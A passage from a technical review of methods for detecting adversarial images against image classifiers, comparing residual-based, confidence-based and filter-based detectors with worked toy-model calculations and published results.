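|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.641 | 0.826 | 0.756 |
| 4/255 | 0.803 | 0.951 | 0.938 |
| 8/255 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.991 |

The noise maps matter most when the perturbation is small. At a perturbation size of 2/255, adding the colour image made the detector worse. Both branches use max pooling from the start, so a detector doesn't have to avoid it, at least when fixed filters have already extracted the residuals and the perturbations are larger than those in steganography.

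The results also give a clue about what the detector had learned. PGD first adds random noise to the image and then starts its gradient steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) is the same attack without the random start. The combined detector, trained on PGD attacks against VGG16, had these AUROCs against attacks on four classifiers:

| Attacked classifier | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.991 | 0.969 |
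| MobileNet | 0.979 | 0.824 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.981 | 0.822 |
| InceptionNetV3 | 0.978 | 0.581 |

If the random start is the only difference, the detector probably relies on leftover random noise for much of its success on the three classifiers it wasn't trained on. That noise looks the same whichever classifier the attacker targets, but random noise of this size does little to fool a classifier. The part of the perturbation that does fool the classifier seems to differ between classifiers, and the detector had difficulty recognising it on InceptionNetV3. The same pattern appears more weakly on CIFAR-10.

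### Fifty-one measurements

*FeatureLens* replaces learned networks and thousands of residual counts with 51 measurements of the whole image. Nine describe its frequencies, such as the share of energy in the middle band. Another 39 describe its gradients, which are how sharply brightness changes and in which directions. One counts edges, one measures texture, and the last uses the maximum mean discrepancy to estimate how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

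The paper calls these measurements "features", but Ilyas and colleagues use that word for properties that help predict an image's class, such as cat or dog. The measurements only need to differ between clean and attacked images. Some could also help predict the class, since photographs of aeroplanes probably contain more smooth sky than photographs of frogs. But using them to detect attacks successfully doesn't show that the perturbations contain evidence for a class.

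Three kinds of small classifier, with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, make the decision. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was usually the best when trained and tested on the same attack. Its accuracy was 99.75% for FGSM, 99.85% for PGD, 99.70% for C&W and 99.50% for DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet images.

Detectors did worse on attacks they hadn't been trained on. An XGBoost detector trained on PGD was 91.6% accurate on C&W, and one trained on C&W was 89.8% accurate on DAmageNet. The AUROCs for these two tests were still 0.998 and 0.993, so the detectors ranked nearly all attacked images above clean ones, but the threshold learned from one attack didn't suit the other. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't adjust the threshold for it, although setting the threshold from clean images alone would at least hold the false positive rate at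 a chosen level.

The paper also tested visual jailbreaks, which are perturbed images meant to make a model that handles both images and text comply with harmful requests. Detection accuracy rose from 86.8% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 98.2% with no limit on the perturbation. Each test had only about 200 images.

*FeatureLens* supports its design with a theorem that a straight boundary can separate clean from attacked images in the space of the 51 measurements. The proof draws the boundary halfway between one clean image and its own attacked copy. This works for any two different points, so the evidence that a single boundary separates clean images in general from attacked ones comes from experiments, not from the proof.

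The experimental results are surprisingly good. On C&W, 51 coarse measurements far outperformed the 34,671 numbers of SRM in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The attacks may have been stronger and therefore easier to detect. The clean and attacked images may also have been resized or saved differently, and the detector could have learned that difference instead of the perturbation. A useful control would be to add random noise of the same size to clean images and process them in the same way, as Feinman and colleagues did.

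The most informative measurements included the share of energy in the middle frequencies and the spread of energy across frequencies. This fits Maiya and colleagues' finding that perturbations on ImageNet are not mainly high-frequency, although the paper's own prediction is that perturbations raise high frequencies.

### When the perturbation imitates another class

Schöttle and colleagues point out a basic difference between steganography and adversarial attacks. Hiding a message produces a new kind of image, which the steganalyst tries to tell apart from ordinary images. An adversarial attacker tries to move an image from one class of natural images to another. If the attack succeeds on every pattern it changes, those patterns will look natural.

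In the toy model, which follows Tsipras and colleagues, a shift of 0.2 gives every weak coordinate exactly the distribution it has in the other class. Because the two classes are equally common, the weak coordinates have the same distribution across attacked images as across clean ones.

The measures that work against noise therefore fail. The average square of the weak coordinates is 1.01 both before and after the attack. Subtracting each weak coordinate from its neighbour removes the shift, because the attack shifts both by the same amount. No other measurement of the weak coordinates can have an AUROC above 0.5, whether it comes from a formula or a large neural network.

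The attack does change how the weak coordinates relate to the strong one. In a clean image, the strong coordinate usually agrees with the sign of $\bar{x}$, the average of the weak coordinates. After the attack, they usually disagree. The strong coordinate matches the label 95% of the time, and the sign of $\bar{x}$ matches it 99.92% of the time before the attack and 0.08% of the time afterwards. The probability of a conflict is therefore

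$$\text{clean: } 0.95 \times 0.0008 + 0.05 \times 0.9992 \approx 0.051,$$

$$\text{attacked: } 0.95 \times 0.9992 + 0.05 \times 0.0008 \approx 0.949.$$

A detector that flags every conflict catches about 95% of attacks and wrongly flags about 5% of clean images. Nearly all of these false alarms are images whose strong coordinate happens to be misleading.

This calculation assumes that the attacker leaves the strong coordinate alone. If the attacker also shifted it by 0.2, it would take a value such as 0.8, which never occurs in a natural image, so a simple check would catch every attack. This easy detection is a quirk of the toy model, like the blank borders of MNIST digits.

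A more sophisticated detector could do little better. A clear conflict is the strongest evidence of an attack that an image can contain, and it is only 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely in an attacked image as in a clean one. The detection rate therefore can't be more than 19 times the false positive rate. A detector that flags 1% of clean images, for example, can catch at most 19% of attacks. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, only about one in 500 images with a clear conflict is adversarial.

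Better evidence of what the picture shows would improve the detector. Suppose each image had three independent strong coordinates instead of one, each right 95% of the time. A majority vote among them would be wrong only 0.7% of the time, and flagging conflicts with that vote would catch about 99% of attacks, with false alarms on about 0.8% of clean images.

For real photographs, this means that a detector has to recognise content as well as texture, and detect when the two don't match. If a picture has the shape of a cat and fine texture typical of dogs, neither is suspicious alone, because both animals are common. Detecting the mismatch requires much of what a robust classifier needs. *FeatureLens* and SPAM have no direct way to identify a cat. The colour branch of Gao and colleagues' detector could in principle learn to, but its training only required it to separate clean images from attacked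 ones.

A newer approach uses a model that already recognises content. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares CLIP's embedding of an image with a fixed set of text prompts and combines the similarities into a single score. The method requires no training on attacked images and no access to the classifier. CLIP was trained on pictures and their descriptions, so its embedding contains much more information about content than a residual does. However, a fixed set of prompts may not reveal a conflict between content and texture when the detector doesn't know which class the attacker was aiming for.

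Real attacks are also less precise than the one in the toy model. An attacker who uses a full budget of 0.3 moves the mean of $\bar{x}$ to $-0.2y$, twice as far from zero as in natural images. Flagging any image in which $\bar{x}$ is more than 0.15 from zero would catch 94% of these attacks and falsely flag 6% of clean images. The perturbation still works by using features, but it overshoots. Higher detection rates at larger budgets are therefore compatible with both views. The high accuracies of residual-based detectors against PGD are also compatible with both, because a perturbation can contain useful features and still leave traces that have little to do with why the attack succeeds.

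Schöttle and colleagues provide some evidence that these traces fade when an attacker has to change more robust features. They averaged the residuals in each MNIST image and set the detection threshold at the highest average for any clean training image, so that false alarms would be very rare. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 1, the detector caught every PGD attack on an ordinary network but only 4.7% of those on an adversarially trained one. Attacks on the adversarially trained network changed pixels more uniformly, so each pixel could still be predicted well from its neighbours.

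### One image, several classifiers

The main practical advantage of an image-only detector is that it doesn't need access to the classifier. Gao and colleagues give the example of commercial services that don't reveal how their models work. One detector can protect several classifiers, and it can stay in place when one of them is updated. By contrast, *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that when a detector takes a classifier's internal activations as input, replacing the classifier can change both the number of inputs and their distribution.

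Gao and colleagues measured how much the detector of Metzen and colleagues, attached to VGG16, depends on which network is attacked. Against PGD, its AUROC was 0.984 for attacks on VGG16 and about 0.59 for attacks on the other three networks. Gao and colleagues' own detector stayed at about 0.98.

This comparison somewhat favours the image-only detector. Some of the images made to fool MobileNet probably didn't fool VGG16, so a detector that protects VGG16 could reasonably let those through.

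An image-only detector can't make this distinction, because it gives an image the same score whichever classifier will process it. Nakkiran's model-specific examples fool their target but almost never fool a sibling network. Flagging one of these images prevents an error if the target will process it, but if the sibling will, the detector usually rejects an image that would have been labelled correctly. Similarly, in the toy model, the attacked image that fools the most accurate classifier usually doesn't fool one that relies only on the strong coordinate.

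Whether this is a problem depends on what the detector is for. A defender who wants to know about any tampering will want to catch failed attacks too, but one who only wants to prevent wrong labels will count many of those as false alarms. Most of the attacks that Schöttle and colleagues' detector missed on the adversarially trained network were harmless, because the network still labelled the images correctly. Together, the detector and that network flagged or correctly labelled at least 96% of attacked images at every budget they tested.

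Image-only detectors also depend indirectly on classifiers, because their training examples come from attacks on particular classifiers. When Gao and colleagues trained their colour-only and noise-only networks on BIM instead of PGD, both detected BIM with AUROCs of about 0.53, hardly better than guessing. The detector attached to VGG16, also trained on BIM, reached 0.998. The pixels contained a usable signal, since the noise-only network detected BIM with an AUROC of 0.963 after training on PGD. But the network did not learn to find that signal when trained on BIM images alone, while VGG16's activations made the difference between clean and attacked images easy to learn.

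## Detectors that also read the classifier's confidence scores

An image-only detector examines every irregularity in an image, whether or not the classifier responds to it. The classifier's confidence scores also give the detector a summary of how that classifier responded to the image.

The overfitted classifier in the toy model, which has accidental weights on 1,000 coordinates of pure noise, shows how much confidence scores can help a detector. Suppose an attacker shifts each noise coordinate by 0.11, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The margin typically falls from about 23 to about 1. A detector that flags small margins has an AUROC of about 0.93. A detector that doesn't know the weights can use only the rise in the average square of the noise coordinates, from 1 to 1.012, which gives an AUROC of 0.58. The margin is computed entirely from the image and the classifier's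 parameters, but it helps because it adds up the 1,000 tiny changes in the one combination that affects the classifier's output.

The scores also depend on which classifier processes the image, so a detector that reads them can fail to flag an adversarial example that fools only a different network.

### Low, ordinary and excessive confidence

The simplest score-reading detector flags images on which the classifier's confidence is low. It works well if attackers stop as soon as the label flips, but many don't. We can see what happens by attacking the most accurate classifier in the toy model with three different shifts. On clean images its margin averages about 23 and varies by about 6 from image to image. The AUROC column treats a small margin as suspicious:

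| Shift of each weak coordinate against the label | Average of the weak coordinates, for label +1 | Typical margin | Images mislabelled | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 23 | 0.03% | – |
| 0.11 | −0.01 | 4 | 46% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | 17 | 99.7% | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | −0.30 | 57 | 100% | below 0.001 |

A shift of 0.11 leaves the weak coordinates almost balanced, so the classifier's confidence is low. A shift of 0.2 gives them the values they have in natural images of the other class, so the margin is within the ordinary range. It is a little below 23 only because the strong coordinate usually still points to the true label. A shift of 0.4 makes the weak coordinates' average three times its natural size, and the classifier's confidence is far higher than it is on any clean image.

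A detector with an AUROC near zero separates attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, but it scores the clean ones as more suspicious. If attacked images nearly always have larger margins than clean ones, a detector that treats large margins as suspicious gets an AUROC of one minus the original value, here above 0.999. Real networks can behave the same way. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.023 under PGD with a budget of 8/255, which would become 0.977 with the sign reversed.

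Reversing the rule permanently would make the detector miss the attacks that stop at the boundary. If half of the attackers in the toy model use a shift of 0.11 and half use 0.4, a small-margin detector has an AUROC of 0.49, about the same as guessing. But a detector that flags any margin below 10 or above 35 catches about 94% of these attacks, with false alarms on about 5% of clean images. Confidence scores can therefore be informative even when the AUROC is close to 0.5, because a signal in both tails can cancel out.

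The two-sided rule catches only 13% of the attacks with a shift of 0.2. These attacks produce margins of ordinary size, so a detector needs other evidence for margins in the middle of the range, such as a conflict between the strong and weak coordinates.

In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) measured how well confidence alone detects different attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On the network VGG16, the AUROC was 0.96 for both C&W and DeepFool, but 0.51 for BIM and 0.50 for PGD. On a vision transformer, which has a very different design, it was 0.95 for C&W, 0.93 for DeepFool, 0.56 for BIM and 0.55 for PGD. They attribute the gap to the high confidence of the errors that BIM and PGD produce. The values near 0.5 could mean that attacked images fall in both tails of the confidence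 distribution, or that the network is about equally confident on clean and attacked images, and the AUROC alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Their own detector estimates which classes each layer's activations indicate, then compares the sequence of estimates with the usual sequence for the predicted class. On VGG16 this gave AUROCs of 0.78 for BIM and 0.79 for PGD, so earlier layers retain evidence that the final confidence doesn't show.

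Yang, Chen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *ML-LOO* (2019). Their detector blanks out each pixel in turn and measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls. For adversarial examples near the decision boundary, these drops vary more from pixel to pixel than for clean images. The method did poorly on attacks with mixed confidence levels, as did several other detectors, including Feinman and colleagues' combination of density and uncertainty. Yang and colleagues suggest that these detectors had captured only what adversarial examples look like near the boundary. They extended their method by taking the same measurement on units in the middle layers, where even high-confidence adversarial examples leave signs of uncertainty.

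An attacker can also choose which tail of the confidence distribution the attacked images fall in. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed an attack at a detector that flags low confidence, the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.027. The attacked images must nearly all have had higher confidence than the clean ones, so a rule that flags both unusually low and unusually high confidence might have caught many of them. The attacker would then aim for confidence scores in the middle of the clean range.

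### When confidence reaches 1

A detector needs logits to use the upper tail, because softmax maps all large margins to confidences near 1. Computers usually store probabilities with about seven significant digits, so in a two-class problem the confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. In the toy model, about 80% of clean images and every image attacked with a shift of 0.4 would have a recorded confidence of 1. The logits would still separate the two groups easily, with margins of about 23 for the clean images and 57 for the attacked ones.

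In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) altered a photograph that a network labelled an arctic fox with a confidence of 0.99. The network labelled three altered versions "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their logits for "radio" were very different. The paper calls such images over-optimised because the attack keeps raising the logit after the confidence has stopped changing.

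Their detector sets a separate upper limit for each class. It takes the largest logit of every correctly classified training image in the class and finds the first and third quartiles, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the values. It then flags any image whose largest logit exceeds

$$Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1).$$

For example, if the quartiles were 12 and 16 and $k$ was 3, the limit would be 28. With $k = 3$, the detector flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on any of the five networks tested, which covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A defender can raise $k$ until no known genuine image crosses the limit, which required values of $k$ between 2.2 and 4.9.

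Ozbulak and colleagues report that the method covers 26% of the "adversarial space" on MNIST and between 75% and 89% on ImageNet. To calculate coverage, they take the range from zero to the highest logit an attack reached and measure how much of it lies above the limit, so these percentages are not detection rates. If an attack can reach 140 and the limit is 28, the coverage is 80%, but an attacker who always stops at 20 is never detected. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could cap the logit, and they recommend the method as a first check that takes little computation, to run before a more complex detector.

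Unusually low scores matter more for some classifiers. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) examined robust networks in which the logit margin is a good guide to an image's distance from the decision boundary. Nearly all the adversarial examples in its tests had margins well below the threshold for flagging an image as fragile. Small margins were expected because the attack searched for the nearest point across the boundary. An attack that pushed images further past the boundary would produce larger margins.

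### All the class scores instead of one gap

A threshold on the margin also ignores the classes below the top two. Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021), in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, compared such a threshold, which Kwon and colleagues had proposed, with a support vector machine trained on all ten class scores for CIFAR-10. The support vector machine can learn a curved boundary, so it can flag scores that are unusual in more than one direction. Half of the images were clean, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%:

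| Network | Attack | Threshold on the top-two gap | All class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | C&W | 89.90% | 90.05% |
| VGG19 | BIM | 85.20% | 98.70% |
| VGG19 | C&W and BIM together | 67.38% | 89.90% |
| ResNet18 | C&W | 93.53% | 93.58% |
| ResNet18 | BIM | 85.48% | 89.48% |
| ResNet18 | C&W and BIM together | 70.45% | 88.30% |

The threshold works tolerably when only one of the attacks occurs, because training can put it on the appropriate side, but it does much worse when both occur. If it correctly classified 90% of clean images and 90% of C&W images but missed every BIM image, its accuracy on the mixture would be 67.5%, very close to the 67.38% measured on VGG19. The detector that uses all the scores loses little accuracy on the mixture.

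The results for BIM on VGG19 probably overstate how useful class scores are for detection. Those perturbations had an average L2 size of 8.99, compared with 0.23 on ResNet18 and 0.05 on GoogLeNet, where accuracy was only 83.60%. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, 8.99 is about five times the largest L2 size that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows on such images. Perturbations that large may produce scores that are unusually easy to recognise.

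Confidence scores are also less useful on harder data sets. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, found that their classifier's average confidence on clean images was 95% on CIFAR-10 but 82% on ImageNet. When clean images often get low confidence, a detector that flags low-confidence inputs raises many false alarms.

### SafetyNet's trade-off

Lu and colleagues also noticed that adversarial examples that are hard to detect from activations are often easy to detect from confidence scores, and vice versa. Examples misclassified with high confidence tended to produce abnormal activations in the classifier's later layers, which the detector could recognise. Attacks such as DeepFool, which stop just past the decision boundary, produced more ordinary activations, but the classifier assigned low confidence to the resulting labels.

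SafetyNet uses both the classifier's activations and its confidence scores. Its main detector reduces each unit's activation to one of a few levels, producing a code for the image. A support vector machine compares this code with codes from clean and attacked images. A separate rule then rejects the image if the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest exceeds 0.25 on CIFAR-10 or 0.5 on ImageNet.

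The ratio test catches only one of the two adversarial versions of the cat photograph. The original has probabilities of 0.844 and 0.114, a ratio of 0.14, so it passes. The minimum-norm version has a ratio of 0.464/0.513, or 0.90, and fails. The fixed-budget version has a ratio of about 0.001 and passes, so the detector would have to catch it from the activation codes.

Lu and colleagues attacked the classifier and the activation detector together, then added the ratio rule. They ran the same test on Metzen and colleagues' detector, the small network attached to a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the percentages of attacked images that were both mislabelled and undetected were:

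| Attack | Activation codes | Codes and ratio rule | Attached network | Attached network and ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 19.73 | 9.86 | 20.73 | 19.69 |
| L2 | 18.70 | 7.32 | 12.30 | 11.57 |
| FGSM | 6.86 | 3.41 | 1.89 | 1.19 |
| DeepFool | 22.01 | 8.32 | 96.24 | 35.39 |

The ratio rule at least halved the failures of the activation codes, while rejecting 7.22% of clean images. It hardly helped the attached network against L0 and L2 attacks, which fooled that network with an average confidence of about 96%. The L2 attack on the activation codes reached only 69%. The trade-off between confidence and ease of detection therefore appears when the second detector makes high confidence hard to achieve, and isn't a general property of adversarial examples.

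The test favours SafetyNet in two ways. The attacks targeted the activation codes but not the ratio rule, so the attacker had no particular reason to raise the confidence. The codes also jump from one level to the next, which gives an attacker very little gradient to follow. Lu and colleagues smoothed the detector to help the attack, but a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

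### PACA: pixels and gradients together

Chen and colleagues built a detector, PACA ("pixel artifacts and confidence artifacts"), that combines the steganalysis approach with a richer measure of confidence. They started from attacks such as DDN, whose perturbations are too faint for the steganalysis method SRM to detect reliably. Comparing 500 clean images with attacked ones, they found that the faint perturbations left small confidence margins, while PGD's larger perturbations left large ones. Confidence scores should therefore be most useful for detecting the attacks that are hardest to detect from pixels.

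In the toy model, larger shifts in the attacker's direction also give larger margins once the label has flipped. But this relationship depends on how the attacker chooses the direction and when the attack stops. A large random perturbation barely changes the margin, while a C&W attack with a high κ uses a larger perturbation to reach higher confidence.

PACA doesn't pass the scores directly to a detector. It uses them to produce a second image, as follows:

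1. The classifier labels the image and gives its predicted class, $k$, a probability of $p_k$.
2. PACA treats the prediction as if it were the true label and calculates the usual training error. This is the confidence loss, $L = -\log p_k$.
3. It calculates how sensitive the loss is to each colour value in the image and discards the signs. The result is a grid of numbers the same size as the image.
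4. One neural network examines the image, and another with the same design examines the grid.
5. PACA adds the two networks' outputs and uses the total to decide whether the image is clean or adversarial.

For the original cat photograph, with a confidence of 0.844, the confidence loss is 0.17. It rises to 0.67 after the minimum-norm attack and falls to 0.001 after the fixed-budget attack. The gradient adds information about which pixels the prediction depends on. In terms of the logits $z_i$ it is

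$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \ne k} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_k).$$

Each term measures how changing the image would raise the logit of class $i$ relative to that of the predicted class, weighted by the probability of class $i$. These weights add up to $1 - p_k$, which is 0.156 for the original photograph, 0.487 after the minimum-norm attack and 0.001 after the fixed-budget attack. As the confidence approaches 1, every weight approaches zero, and so does the gradient unless the logits become extremely sensitive to the image. A confident clean photograph and a confident adversarial one can then both produce an almost blank grid.

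The gradient stream therefore mainly detects adversarial examples in the lower tail. The image stream has to detect those in the upper tail from traces in the pixels, and its design borrows from steganalysis. It avoids average pooling in the early layers and uses shortcut connections, which carry a faint signal past several layers unchanged. Before the final decision, it records how the outputs of its filters vary together instead of averaging each one.

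Chen and colleagues trained a separate version of PACA for each attack and tested it on attackers who didn't know about it. The classifier was ResNet34, and the accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Attack | SRM | PACA |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool, which changes few pixels | 53.39% | 98.30% |
| EAD, which also favours sparse changes | 74.82% | 89.22% |
| C&W | 87.24% | 96.05% |
| DDN | 65.62% | 91.47% |
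| PGD | 99.68% | 99.32% |

PACA greatly improved on SRM for the faint or sparse attacks but gained nothing on PGD, where the pixels alone were already sufficient. Results were similar on Caltech-256, a smaller collection of photographs. Accuracy on DDN rose from 78.10% with SRM to 97.29% with PACA, but accuracy on C&W, already 97.59% with SRM, barely changed. PACA was also more accurate than SRM on attacks left out of training, where SRM was often close to chance.

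Removing parts of PACA shows where the improvement comes from:

| Detector | DDN | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| Full PACA | 91.47% | 96.05% |
| Without the image stream | 91.07% | 68.47% |
| Without the gradient stream | 76.19% | 92.16% |
| Logits alone, with a small network | 75.75% | 60.61% |

The gradient stream accounts for almost all of the detector's performance on DDN, and the image stream accounts for most of it on C&W. Chen and colleagues set κ to 1 for C&W, so the attack aimed for a margin of 1 instead of stopping at the boundary. That modest extra confidence may help explain why the gradient stream did so much worse on C&W, although the two attacks differ in other ways. On both attacks, the gradient was considerably more useful than the logits, so the pattern of sensitive pixels seems to contain evidence beyond the confidence. The comparison doesn't include PGD, the attack for which the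 vanishing gradient should matter most.

*GraN* (2020) describes an earlier detector that partly remedies the vanishing gradient. It also treats the prediction as the true label, but it measures the gradient with respect to the classifier's weights and summarises it with one number per layer. It smooths the image before calculating the loss but keeps the label predicted for the original, which helps only if smoothing weakens the attack. Suppose the network labels an altered cat photograph "dog" with a confidence of 0.999, but gives "dog" a probability of only 0.2 after smoothing. The probabilities of the other classes, which weight the terms of the gradient, then total 0.8 instead of 0.001.

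Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew all about PACA. They modified C&W to minimise the sum of the perturbation's size, the classifier's loss and the detector's loss, so that the image would fool both. On ImageNet, the success rate fell from 77.80% for the ordinary attack to 7.00%, and the perturbation's average L2 size rose from 0.1430 to 0.1594. On Caltech-256, the success rate fell from 77.50% to 8.90%.

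These results are weak evidence that PACA resists informed attackers. The test used a single objective that added the three terms, and weighting them differently might have worked much better. Even the ordinary attack failed on more than a fifth of the images, while C&W succeeded on every eligible image in the tests by Capelli and colleagues. The gradient stream may also have made the search harder. To fool it, an attacker must calculate how the gradient itself changes with the image, and in networks such as ResNet34 much of that gradient changes only in sudden jumps.

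Another reason for doubt is that the attack on PACA increased the perturbation's size by only about 11% before it mostly failed, and a more persistent attacker might have increased it further. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) tested a simpler detector on CIFAR-10 that flags images where the classifier's gradient is large. The detector caught 96% of PGD images and all of the ordinary C&W images, with false alarms on 6% of clean ones. It caught only 22% after the attacker added a penalty for a large gradient. Evasion was possible, but it raised the typical perturbation from 0.34 to 0.81 in L2 size.

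### Does low confidence indicate a model-specific example?

Chen and colleagues observed that faint perturbations tend to leave low confidence. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that PGD produces a larger share of model-specific examples at small budgets than at large ones. Together, these findings suggest that the lower tail of confidence might contain more model-specific examples and the upper tail more feature-using ones. If so, the gradient stream would mostly catch perturbations that exploit quirks of one network, while the image stream would mostly handle those that change features of the data.

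Neither study tested this inference. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether their adversarial examples transferred to sibling networks, and Crawford and colleagues didn't measure confidence. The studies also used different attacks. Chen and colleagues used DDN, a minimum-norm attack, whereas Crawford and colleagues used PGD, which may have produced some high-confidence errors even at a budget of 1/255.

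The toy model also shows that confidence alone can't identify the kind of attack. Shifting the informative weak coordinates by 0.11 produces a feature-using attack with low confidence. Shifting the overfitted classifier's noise coordinates by 0.4 changes the margin by 80 and produces a model-specific attack with extremely high confidence. In real networks, any link between confidence and the kind of attack would be a statistical tendency that depends on how attackers use their budgets. A direct test would be to attack the same images at several budgets and record both the target's confidence and the siblings' response.

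## Detectors that compare two classifications

Comparison detectors add a second classification, either by changing the image or by using a different classifier. A confidence score describes only one classification, so it can't show whether a small change to the image would alter the label.

Two of these detectors do nearly the same thing to the image, although the reasoning behind one fits the noise view and the other's starts from the features view. Comparing them is a way to test how much it matters which view a designer holds.

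### The same filter for different reasons

Xu, Evans and Qi published feature squeezing in 2018. Despite the name, its logic fits the noise view. An image can hold far more fine detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room to hide a perturbation. The detector removes some of that detail and checks whether the classifier's output changes:

1. Classify the image and record the class probabilities.
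2. Make several simplified copies. One has fewer colours. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. A third averages small patches of the image that look alike, a method called non-local means.
3. Classify each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's.
5. Flag the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

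Suppose a classifier gives an attacked photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.001 for cat, 0.999 for dog and 0 for truck, and gives a smoothed copy 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The absolute differences add up to 0.699 + 0.749 + 0.05 = 1.498, out of a possible 2. If smoothing the unaltered photograph changes its probabilities from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the total is 0.088.

Reducing the number of colours only partly resembles removing noise, because rounding erases some small changes and enlarges others. With 16 levels per colour, the levels are 17 steps apart. If an attacker raises a value from 100 to 102, both values round to 102 and the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a value from 110 to 112, the two values round to 102 and 119, and the change grows from 2 to 17. Across a wide range of values, the average change is still about 2. Rounding therefore erases a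 perturbation in smooth areas, where neighbouring values round to the same level, but a pattern spread over varied texture can survive.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Filter*, started from the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that networks use patterns people cannot understand. They call these patterns recessive features, and the ones people recognise dominant features. An attack that people can't see, they argue, must strengthen recessive features and leave dominant ones almost unchanged. Removing the recessive features should then change the label of an attacked image but not of a clean one. Their detector works as follows:

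1. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes to rapid ones. JPEG compression uses the same transform.
2. Keep only the lowest frequencies, a share α in each direction, and set the rest to zero. With α = 0.75, an image of 32 by 32 pixels keeps 24 × 24 = 576 of its 1,024 patterns per colour.
3. Convert the result back into an image.
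4. Classify both images and flag the input if the labels differ.

Deleting high frequencies is a way of smoothing an image, so Feature-Filter could easily have been one of the simplified copies in feature squeezing. Liu and colleagues compared it with several of those copies, one at a time, on CIFAR-10 images attacked with C&W:

| Change to the image | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
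| Feature-Filter, α = 0.9 | 98.2% | 3.0% |
| Feature-Filter, α = 0.5 | 96.2% | 34.0% |
| Non-local means | 90.6% | 3.0% |
| 16 levels per colour | 89.0% | 2.5% |
| 8 levels per colour | 93.9% | 7.3% |
| Median of 2 × 2 pixels | 95.1% | 18.0% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 93.3% | 14.5% |

Feature-Filter did best, with an AUROC of 0.962, only slightly above the 0.958 for non-local means. On ImageNet, Feature-Filter with α = 0.8 caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms, although that test had only 50 attacked images. The test didn't include PGD.

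### Where the two explanations differ

If perturbations are noise, a filter should restore the right label without removing anything from clean images that the classifier needs. If they are features, the result depends on which features the filter removes and what evidence the classifier has left.

The toy model gives exact figures for three cases. In each case, the detector replaces every coordinate except the strong one with the average of its block of ten, classifies the result, and flags the input if the label changes. The attacker shifts 1,000 coordinates by 0.2.

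| What the attacker shifts | What averaging removes | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overfitted classifier's pure noise coordinates | Most of the perturbation | 97% | 0.6% |
| The weak coordinates | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Weak coordinates whose signal alternates in sign | The perturbation and the features | 95% | 5% |

The noise coordinates behave as the noise view predicts. Averaging leaves the attack on the ordinary weak coordinates intact, so the classifier gives the same wrong answer before and after averaging.

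For the last case, suppose the toy model's weak coordinates instead alternate between +0.1y and −0.1y, plus the usual noise, forming a high-frequency pattern. Averaging then erases this pattern in both clean and attacked images, so the second label depends only on the strong coordinate. The detector now checks whether the fragile and robust evidence agree, which is the logic of Feature-Filter. It gives the same result as an image-only detector that flags conflicts between the strong and weak coordinates.

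A filter can therefore detect adversarial examples that use features, but only if it removes the attacked features and the classifier still works without them. Feature-Filter assumes that the features people can't see are in the high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues' measurements suggest that this assumption fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet, where perturbations work mostly through low and middle frequencies.

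The false alarms also favour the features view. Fifty people labelled filtered ImageNet photographs for Liu and colleagues and were right 96.5% of the time at α = 0.6, a setting that deletes 64% of the wave patterns. The same setting changed the network's label on 10% of clean ImageNet photographs and 21% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so deleting the detail affected the networks more than it affected people. This doesn't prove that the networks had been using the detail as evidence, because they had probably never seen filtered images in training, and unfamiliar images can cause errors for other reasons.

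Ordinary noise causes false alarms too. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs without changing the network's label, Feature-Filter at α = 0.9 wrongly flagged about 21% of them as adversarial.

### Familiar and unfamiliar changes

If feature-using examples keep their wrong label after mild changes to the image, comparison detectors should mainly catch model-specific ones. Crawford and colleagues' test supports this. After flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label, compared with only 4% of deliberately model-specific ones. A detector built on those changes would miss nearly all ordinary PGD attacks.

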